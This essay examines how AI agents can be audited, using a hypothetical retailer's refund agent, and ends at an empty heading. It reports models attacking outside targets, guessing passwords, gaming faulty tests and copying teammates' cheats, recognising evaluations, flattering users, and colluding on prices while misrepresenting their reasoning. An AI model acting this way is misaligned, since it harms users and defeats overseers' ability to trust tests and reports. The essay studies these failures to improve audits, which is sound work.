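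The tested inputs may also not resemble real ones. Suppose 95% of the auditor's test cases involve single-item orders, where the agent makes mistakes 2% of the time, and 5% involve larger orders, where it makes mistakes 15% of the time. The measured error rate is 2.65%. If 30% of real cases involve larger orders, the error rate in use is 5.9%. In general, the error rate is Σ wₖeₖ, where *wₖ* is the share of cases of kind *k* and *eₖ* is the error rate on them. An auditor who knows the real shares can use them to correct the estimate, but can't correct for a kind of case that nobody tested.

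OpenAI's report on testing one of its models, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), shows how much one omission can matter. The UK's AI Security Institute gave the model simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code into other people's open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. These were instructions to a model rather than audit requirements, but the people who write either have to think of the internet beforehand.

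### Pressure vessels and ordinary software

A pressure vessel's main job is to hold its contents without leaking or bursting. An inspector can fill it with water at well above its working pressure, and if it holds, it will hold at lower pressures too. But passing a hard test doesn't show that a language model will pass easier ones. A customer service agent that copes with a furious customer and three partly returned orders may still mishandle a polite customer who misspells "trainers".

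Ordinary software is harder to inspect than a pressure vessel, but an auditor can at least read it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, a 2026 paper on aviation certification, explains that aviation auditors record a finding when they come across code that no requirement calls for or behaviour that no test covers. They can therefore discover some omissions by working backwards from the program. According to the paper, aviation experts accept that this method doesn't work for AI, because nobody can trace a learned system's behaviour to requirements. In the refund agent's model, for example, none of the billions of weights is there to enforce the £200 limit.

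Engineers can prove that some programs meet their specification on every possible input. This solves the problem of unrealistic tests, but the specification itself can still be wrong. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark for such proofs, therefore has an independent checker try to write a program that passes the proof but that any reader of the original request would call wrong. An auditor could similarly try to describe a terrible refund agent that would pass the audit, and would probably think of the vouchers fairly quickly.

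Nobody could complete the list, though. The retailer uses a language model partly because it can't write down the right response to every message. Otherwise, it could have built the agent as an ordinary program. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists specifying measurable constraints as one of the core challenges of AI auditing. It gives fairness as an example of a notion that regulators have managed to specify, using the four-fifths rule.

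### Same test score, different behaviour

Two models with the same test score may behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary tests. They trained 50 copies of an image-recognition model on the same data, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training.

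| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated photos | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Photos with motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Objects in varied settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The low averages are also a problem, but an auditor could discover them by testing any one copy. The differences between copies are harder to deal with. The copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary photos was almost no help in predicting its score on pixelated ones.

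The researchers found the same pattern in models that look for diabetic eye disease. Ten models differed only in the random starting point of their final training stage. Their results varied more on images from a camera type not used in training than on the standard test set. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the fifth. A clinic using the fifth type could not have chosen between them from their test results.

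These models are long out of date, but a current model can also look good on average and behave badly in one setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that an automated check flagged Mythos 5.1 for misusing or searching for passwords and other credentials in 0.43% of training episodes. When researchers gave Mythos 5.1 desktop tasks behind a login screen without supplying a password, it tried to guess one every time. An auditor whose tests included no login screens would have had little reason to expect this.

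### When a measure becomes a target

Once a certificate depends on a number, the audited company has a reason to improve that number in the easiest way it can. Suppose the specification allows complaints about at most 2% of refund conversations. The retailer can meet that limit by making better refund decisions or by moving the complaints link to a page that hardly anyone visits.

AI developers have already done something similar with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some developers privately tested many variants and published only the best score. This raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. If chance moves each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest of ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average.

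Developers also had unequal access to the votes and prompts. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. Even limited extra data could more than double a model's performance on a related test. The paper concludes that developers were fitting their models to the Arena rather than improving them in general. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) suggests that such rankings measure how persuasive typical users find the answers. That seems too strong, since correct answers are often more persuasive, but a high rank is weak evidence of how well a model does long, consequential tasks.

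An audit scheme would have the same problem if it let the retailer submit ten versions of its agent and then certified the best one. The scheme could reduce the problem by keeping test cases secret and publishing every attempt.

Training can also make the model itself pursue a bad measure. When Anthropic investigated the password guessing, it found training tasks that showed a login screen but supplied no password, so guessing improved the model's score. It then checked every computer-use environment in the training mix and found that about half rewarded cheating or left the model a way to cheat. Anthropic had tested the environments before using them, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the ways to cheat.

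### How often do models recognise a test?

A test is also less informative to an auditor if the model can recognise it as a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors. A 2025 benchmark with different transcripts had reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents' work. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own.

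Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as it could. For the older GPT-5.5, the figure was 27.7% at the lower of these two reasoning settings.

How often a model's reasoning shows awareness of a test varies a lot between tests. When OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its own staff in a simulator, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of them. The figure was 0.76% for the original work, which several models had done. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the rate in its tests was extremely low.

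A model that doesn't mention the test may still have recognised it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. A simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary conversation using each model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness. The classifier may have picked up some other differences between test prompts and ordinary chats.

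### What recognition does to a test result

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. Covert behaviour increased when they removed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. OpenAI also notes that a model may be careless because it believes nothing in the test is real, which would make it look worse than it is.

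Some testers have concluded that they can't rely on their own results. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised the scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in Astra were not substantial evidence either way. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue any alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

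An auditor can calculate how much evidence is left after discarding the tests that an agent visibly recognised. Suppose testers attack the refund agent 1,000 times and never succeed. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could be as high as 0.3%. If the agent's reasoning mentions a test in 400 of those attempts and the auditor discards them, the limit rises to 0.5%. If the agent recognised another 500 as tests without saying so, only 100 valid attempts would remain and the limit would be 3%, but the auditor would have no way of knowing that. Test cases copied from real conversations would probably be harder to recognise, though the retailer would first have to remove customers' personal details.

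### Are all engineering standards incomplete?

Standards for pressure vessels work well even though none lists every way a vessel can fail, partly because failures repeat. When a vessel bursts, engineers find out why and add a rule, and the next vessel made from the same steel obeys the same physics. AI testers also learn from failures. The AI Security Institute designed its hacking test after models attacked real open-source projects. But a more capable model can fail in ways its predecessors couldn't, as Anthropic found with its training environments.

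Engineers also add safety margins to protect against causes of failure they haven't thought of. The refund agent's £200 limit is one such margin. If the retailer's software enforces it outside the model, the retailer can't lose more than £200 on a single refund without staff approval, whether the cause is fraud, a typo or something nobody has imagined. Incomplete standards therefore work best when they limit the damage a system can do. Setting a similar margin for wrongly refusing customers is much harder.

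### Requiring outcomes

A specification can also state the required outcome and leave the method open. The requirement "At least 99% of customers who are owed a cash refund receive it within 14 days" would catch the vouchers, the hidden complaints link and many faults nobody has thought of, whereas a requirement to install a particular filter would catch none of these.

But outcomes are harder to audit. The auditor has to work out who was owed a refund, including customers who gave up after two messages. Before launch there are no real outcomes to measure, so the auditor has to use test cases instead. A company can also pursue the required outcome at the expense of others. The retailer could meet the 99% requirement by paying everyone who asks, including fraudsters, so the specification would need a second requirement on wrongly paid refunds.

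### Searching openly for harm

Auditors can add open-ended testing to the checklist. For each model it tests, Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions in which another AI model explores how the tested model behaves, starting from about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. A third model scores every transcript on the same several dozen qualities, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for political propaganda. This can reveal problems where nobody thought to look for them.

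Testing with realistic conversations can still miss rare behaviour. If the refund agent did something terrible in one conversation out of 10,000, a tester who held 4,100 realistic conversations would have only about a 34% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999⁴¹⁰⁰). In a year with 100,000 conversations, it would happen to about ten customers. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours can't be characterised well with any feasible number of sessions, and calls this an inherent limitation of testing behaviour.

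### Precise or broad requirements?

An auditor who discovers the vouchers through open-ended testing still needs a requirement to judge them against. If the specification contains only precise rules, such as the £200 limit, the auditor may have no grounds to report a nonconformity. A broad rule such as "The agent shall treat customers fairly" would provide grounds, but a second auditor might consider a voucher fair, and the retailer could reasonably object that nobody had warned it that vouchers would count as unfair.

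An auditor who wants to please the client can also take advantage of broad requirements by reading a word like "fairly" generously, but would struggle to excuse a £250 refund that went out without approval. Broad requirements therefore make most sense where the client doesn't choose the auditor, though precise ones offer some protection even where it does.

A scheme can combine precise rules for whatever the auditor can count, such as refund limits, logs and error rates on realistic cases, with a broad rule against harming customers. To apply the broad rule, the auditor would have to describe the harm, show the evidence and explain the judgement. The first auditor to object to the vouchers might have a long argument with the retailer. If other auditors then found the same practice elsewhere, the scheme owner could write a precise rule about vouchers.

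## How long does an audit finding stay true?

Suppose the auditor objects to the vouchers, the retailer corrects its agent, and the audit report records that customers who are owed cash now get it. The finding is true on the day of the test. It can become false without anyone at the retailer deciding to change anything, because:

- the model supplier updates the model;
- the company that runs the model changes its software, hardware or settings;
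- the agent's stored memories and the documents it looks up accumulate;
- shoppers and fraudsters learn what works on the agent.

These are all forms of drift, meaning change in a system's behaviour, or in the conditions it meets, after its assessment. Researchers have measured changes by suppliers and hosts fairly well, but have hardly measured the other forms.

### How much can one update change?

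Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. In March, 52% of its programs ran and passed their tests, and in June 10% did.

In the programming test, the June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. The model had become better at programming but less useful to customers whose software ran its code directly. An update can therefore make an audit finding untrue even if it improves the model.

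Average accuracy can also understate how much a model's answers change. On a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some answers differ even between runs of the same version, so the researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7% for the June version, whereas 27% of answers changed between the March and June versions.

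OpenAI had labelled those two versions with different dates, so customers could tell them apart. That isn't always possible. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT-5 responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion outweighed helpful behaviour about tenfold. In October, under the same model name, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by roughly as much. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts. The model name was "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI can point at a newer version at any time, so a retailer that used such a name would have agreed in advance to unannounced updates.

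Some suppliers also promise not to change a named version. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), states that it does not update "the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". Evidence that suppliers secretly break such promises is thin. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) infers an unannounced update to a dated version of GPT-4o, because an effect present in eight runs in May 2026 measured exactly zero in all eight in June. But a fault in the experiment's own software could also have produced those zeros.

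### How often do models change under the same name?

Most companies use a rented model through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the model and receive its answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints, each a model as offered by one provider, every hour for more than four months. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first piece of its reply. These probabilities normally vary around a stable average, so a large, sudden shift suggests that somebody has changed the endpoint.

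The researchers found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied widely by provider, with 2.2 a year for Fireworks and none for OpenAI in 6.9 years of observation. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many providers host.

Nobody has confirmed what these changes were. The researchers asked four providers. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Some of the detected changes may not have mattered to users. One looked like a superficial change in how the provider split text into pieces. But the researchers set a high threshold for flagging a change, so they may have missed small ones.

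Most endpoints don't reveal those probabilities, but another method needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts on which two first words are almost exactly tied, so that even a tiny change to the model affects which word it tends to produce. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* and found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, although with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 5. The researchers had also selected cheap endpoints, which may be less stable than expensive ones. One of the eight changes matched a provider's public notice that requests for a Mistral model would now go to a different model. A retailer that hadn't read the notice would have been running an unaudited model under the audited model's name.

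### The same model on different machines

A host can change a model's behaviour without a new version from its developer. For example, it can store the weights less precisely to save money. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints differed. One of Perplexity's was about as far from the original as a different company's model would have been. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this.)

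In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent a fixed set of prompts to several hosts of the same Kimi model. In November 2025, almost every check of one host, DeepInfra, found a change, while checks of the model's developer, Moonshot, found none. In December, they detected a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. Few companies would think to ask their auditor about such routine maintenance.

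Some resellers appear to supply something other than the model they name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one unofficial reseller's "GPT-5" gave measurably different answers to maths and science questions than OpenAI's did. But a difference doesn't prove fraud, because honest providers also alter outputs through undocumented settings, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out.

Whether a model reasons before answering is a particularly important setting for safety tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes training a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it looked no worse than a model trained only on good advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model behaved worse the more harmful advice it had seen. Companies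 sometimes turn reasoning down to save time and money. If the retailer did this after the audit, the change could expose faults that were already present during the tests.

### Memory, documents and users

An agent's behaviour can also change during a long task. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that models from ten organisations don't reliably keep their trained helpful-assistant manner through long coding sessions. Its main results rest on one representative session, with two others as a check. An auditor who tests the refund agent only in short, fresh conversations could miss this problem.

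There is much less evidence on stored documents. *RADE* (2026) argues that one-off evaluation is inadequate when search indexes, tools and policies keep changing, but does not measure how quickly these changes make a finding false.

The way people use a system also changes. By May 2025, OpenAI had noticed many people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. A test set that matched real use in 2024 would have contained too few of those conversations for 2025. Attackers also share what they learn. Chen and colleagues tested an attack from a website where users voted for the best ways to get past ChatGPT's safeguards. It succeeded on 78% of sensitive questions with GPT-4 in March 2023 and on 31% in June. Updates can therefore make an old attack less effective, even as attackers look for new ones. Neither example gives a yearly rate that an auditor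 could use.

### OpenAI withdraws an update

In the year after launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. It had to withdraw one of these, the April 2025 update, because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

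OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it.

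The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The faulty version of ChatGPT was in use for roughly five days. An auditor who tested ChatGPT on one random day of the year would have had about a 1 in 70 chance of encountering it, and would also have needed a test for sycophancy to detect the fault. An annual audit of OpenAI's procedures had a better chance of helping. An auditor who asked which release test covered each published rule could have found months earlier that the test for sycophancy was missing. But the audit specification would have had to require that comparison, and OpenAI would still have had to build the test and act on the result.

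### Anthropic's three faults

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made answers worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults in unusual detail.

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
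- On 25 August, Anthropic put a faulty configuration on some servers. Claude occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- In late August, new code for choosing the next word exposed an older fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The system sometimes discarded the most probable word. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, and Anthropic had removed it in the belief that it was no longer necessary. It reversed the new code for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

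Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Its tests didn't reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.

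The misrouting lasted about a month, so an audit on one random day of the year would have had about a 1 in 12 chance of falling within it. For most of that month, an auditor who held 300 test conversations could have expected two or three to reach the wrong servers. Those might have looked like ordinary errors, and the auditor would have seen the correct model name and version throughout.

An audit of procedures might have found one important weakness, which was that Anthropic did not continuously run its quality tests on the live systems customers used. Anthropic later promised to start doing so. But the specification would have had to require continuous testing, and an auditor would have had little reason to ask about one compiler workaround.

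### How quickly does a finding age?

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that changes big enough to make a finding false arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per year, and that only the next audit puts things right. The chance that the finding still holds after *t* years is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the whole interval *T* between audits gives the expected share of the time for which the finding holds:

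(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

| Invalidating changes per year | Audit every three months | Every year | Every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 95% | 86% |
| 1 | 88% | 63% | 32% |
| 2.4 | 75% | 38% | 14% |
| 5 | 57% | 20% | 7% |

The columns correspond to AIUC-1's outside tests, ISO/IEC 42001's yearly visits, and the three years that a control may go unchecked if auditors skip it during those visits.

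These figures are averages over the interval. A buyer reading an 11-month-old report should instead use e^(−rt). At a rate of one change a year, the finding has only a 40% chance of still holding.

One change a year is close to the 0.86 that Chauvin and colleagues measured in 2025, but most changes to a model probably leave most findings true. If one change in ten invalidates a given finding, that finding's rate is about 0.1 a year, and an annual audit looks good. The rate also depends on the finding. If ordinary software enforces the £200 limit, a new model can't break it, whereas a measured error rate could change with any update. A certificate also depends on many findings. If 20 of them each had an independent rate of 0.1, the rates would add up to 2 a year, and all 20 would be true at once for an average of only 43% of the year between annual audits.

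The other assumptions matter too:

- *Every system has the same rate.* In reality some are much more stable than others. If half the systems had two changes a year and half had none, the average would still be one, but findings would hold for 72% of the year instead of 63%.
- *The finding was true to begin with.* If the auditor is right only 90% of the time, 63% falls to 57%.
- *The next audit always notices.* If it doesn't, the false finding survives for another interval.
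- *Nobody corrects the problem earlier.* OpenAI took five days and Anthropic about a month. With one change a year and a month to repair each, the finding would hold about 92% of the time in the long run, even without another audit.

### Can the company's own controls fill the gap?

Defenders of management certificates can fairly reply that this last assumption is unrealistic, because such a certificate is meant to show that the retailer can deal with changes between audits. If the retailer's own tests catch four out of five harmful changes before they reach customers, a rate of one a year falls to 0.2. Findings would then hold for 91% of the time with annual audits and 75% with audits every three years.

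Both incidents partly support this reply, because the companies repaired the faults long before an annual audit would have taken place. But their release checks had missed the faults, and the companies learned of them only through complaints or other signals from users. Even after procedures improved, three more changes in March and April 2026 made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, noticeably worse. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and restored it only on 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Anthropic also introduced a fault in how the product stored earlier work, and it reports that an instruction to write less reduced the quality of the code.

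Internal checks missed these problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds from customers, that the storage fault appeared only in old sessions, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Meanwhile a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic has since promised broader tests for every change to its standing instructions, and more gradual releases.

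The retailer has fewer engineers than Anthropic and can't see its supplier's servers. But it has its own refund records and complaints, which could reveal a sudden rise in wrong refusals within days if somebody reads them. The procedure for reading them can also lapse. An auditor may find in March that a named employee reviews complaints every week, and that employee may leave in May. A finding about the procedure probably stays true longer than an error rate does, but none of these studies measured how long.

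## What can an audit say about agents that interact?

Even if the refund agent hasn't changed since its audit, replies from the shoe manufacturer's agent affect what it does next. Some faults appear only when the two agents work together, so the companies can't conclude that connecting them is safe just because each agent passed its own audit.

### Two certified agents and one pair of boots

Suppose the manufacturer's agent can credit a retailer up to £150 per claim without approval, and the refund agent has its usual limit of £200. A shopper returns a £120 pair of boots because a sole has come off.

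1. The refund agent pays the shopper £120 and sends the manufacturer's agent a claim for the same amount.
2. The manufacturer's agent credits the retailer £120 and replies: "Fault confirmed. Customer is due £120."
3. The refund agent treats this as a new fault report, pays the shopper another £120 and sends another claim.
4. The manufacturer's agent checks that the retailer really paid the second refund, credits it, and confirms the fault again.

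After ten rounds the shopper has £1,200 for a £120 pair of boots. Each payment was below the limit, so no employee had to approve it. The retailer's accounts don't show a loss, because a credit matches each refund. The manufacturer has paid £1,080 too much, and may not notice until somebody compares its credits with the number of faulty boots.

### What each agent assumes about the other

Software engineers can address this kind of problem with assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists developed around 1980 for programs that run side by side. For each component, engineers write down a guarantee *G* and the assumption *A* about its surroundings that *G* depends on. Before connecting two components, they check that *G₁* implies *A₂* and that *G₂* implies *A₁*. They also check that the two guarantees together imply the property they want from the pair, which here is that no shopper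 gets back more than they paid.

| | Refund agent | Manufacturer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Pays once per fault report, and claims only for refunds it has paid | Credits only claims for faulty shoes that the retailer has refunded, and reports each fault it confirms |
| Assumption | Each fault report concerns a new fault | Each claim concerns a different pair of shoes |
| Does the other agent's guarantee satisfy the assumption? | No, because a report may confirm a fault that the retailer has already refunded | No, because the retailer may have refunded the same pair twice |

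Throughout the loop, both agents keep their guarantees as literally written, but both assumptions fail. Fixing only one agent isn't enough. If the retailer limited its agent to one claim per pair of shoes, the manufacturer would lose nothing extra, but the refund agent would still pay the shopper a second time when the first reply arrived.

The two checks are also circular, since each guarantee relies on the other. For a rule such as "never pay twice", engineers can resolve this by reasoning one message at a time. If both agents have kept their guarantees so far, both assumptions have held so far, so neither agent breaks its guarantee with the next message. This argument fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen. For example, if each agent guarantees to pay the shopper once the other company accepts responsibility, both could wait forever.

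Assume-guarantee reasoning works best when engineers can prove each guarantee. For an agent built on a language model, an auditor usually has only a success rate on test messages, which may not hold when another company's agent sends different kinds of messages. An audit scheme could still require each certificate to list what the agent assumes about the agents it deals with. Someone who compared the two lists would have a good chance of spotting the loop.

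### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also lists seven risk factors, including network effects and unequal information.

The refund loop is miscoordination, because both companies want the shopper paid once. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, gives an example of conflict in which a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks any refund above a threshold. The pricing agents of two competing shops might collude by both settling on high prices.

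*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that shared communication standards and good error handling can reduce miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion arise because agents do what serves their goals. If the specification required every message about the boots to carry the same claim number, that would probably stop the refund loop, and an auditor could easily check it. The same rule would not stop two pricing agents from colluding when both earn more at a higher price.

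### Cheating that spreads between agents

The best experimental evidence that an agent's behavior depends on the agents around it comes from programming tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. Their instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned a wrong answer to pass the faulty test.

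Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each other's submissions. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

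| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is probably due to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system accepts work that passes the visible tests. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, while 4 of 68 agents cheated with an empty record and no such sentence. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them.

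Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another experiment, Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, which reduced copying from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest teammate, 82% of agents cheated if the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had not.

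These experiments all used programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. It is therefore unclear how often such cheating would start by itself in a real company, or whether refund agents would copy each other's bad refunds.

However, the experiments suggest a simple test. In several of Vaid's experiments, the teammates weren't live agents, and a planted record of their work was enough to change how an agent behaved. An auditor could similarly add a note to a test order showing that another agent had refunded worn-out trainers against the policy, then see whether the refund agent did the same. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) therefore seems to go too far when it states that problems such as collusion and cascading failures cannot be predicted from safety evaluations of single agents. But the auditor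 would have to think of adding such a note first, and an ordinary test of the agent alone would not show that it was needed.

### 32,640 pairs

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, one planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% were cheating by the end. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a test on that problem alone would have missed the cheating seen on the first.

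A group of 256 agents contains 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 pairs. Testing each pair for an hour would take an auditor about 20 years of full-time work. The group also contains 2,763,520 possible sets of three. The order of events can matter too, and two agents that each take ten actions can interleave them in 184,756 different ways.

An auditor needn't run this many tests. With six neighbours each, 256 agents have only 768 direct links, and many of a company's agents may be copies of one version. The auditor could test one example of each kind of link, and then a sample of longer chains. But cheating in Vaid's networks passed from neighbour to neighbour, so two agents with no direct link could still affect each other.

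### Pricing agents can collude without exchanging a message

Economists worried about pricing software before they worried about language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the concern that algorithms keep prices above the competitive level even though nobody designed them to collude. Earlier algorithms often needed long training before this happened, whereas a language model can start from written instructions. In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues found that agents built on language models could reach such prices on their own, and that harmless-looking phrases in their prompts could raise prices further.

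Two sellers can keep a price high without any agreement if both care enough about the future. Suppose two shops sell the same boots and, at the high price, split a profit of £100 a day evenly. If one undercuts the other, it takes the whole £100 for a day, then the other retaliates and both earn nothing from then on. If a shop values each day at δ times the day before, keeping the high price is worth £50 / (1 − δ) and undercutting is worth £100, so the high price can last if δ is at least ½. With *n* shops the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, or ¾ for four shops.

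Whether the price stays high depends on both shops' agents, so an auditor can't determine this by examining only one of them. Requiring the agent not to agree prices with competitors wouldn't help either, because the agents can keep prices high without communicating. The auditor could instead run the agent against several simulated rivals and compare its prices with the competitive level.

Auditors cannot reliably replace this test by reading the agents' reasoning. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers. The model whose written reasoning most accurately reflected what its prices depended on still set prices above the competitive level. The most collusive model stated its intent to cooperate but misrepresented how it arrived at its prices.

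It is less clear how much of this would happen in real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that earlier studies typically used identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, whereas real competitors may use different models, prompts and information. Testing mixed markets takes a lot of data. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) uses 44,000 pricing decisions per model to test models from four providers against one another.

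### What the frameworks ask for

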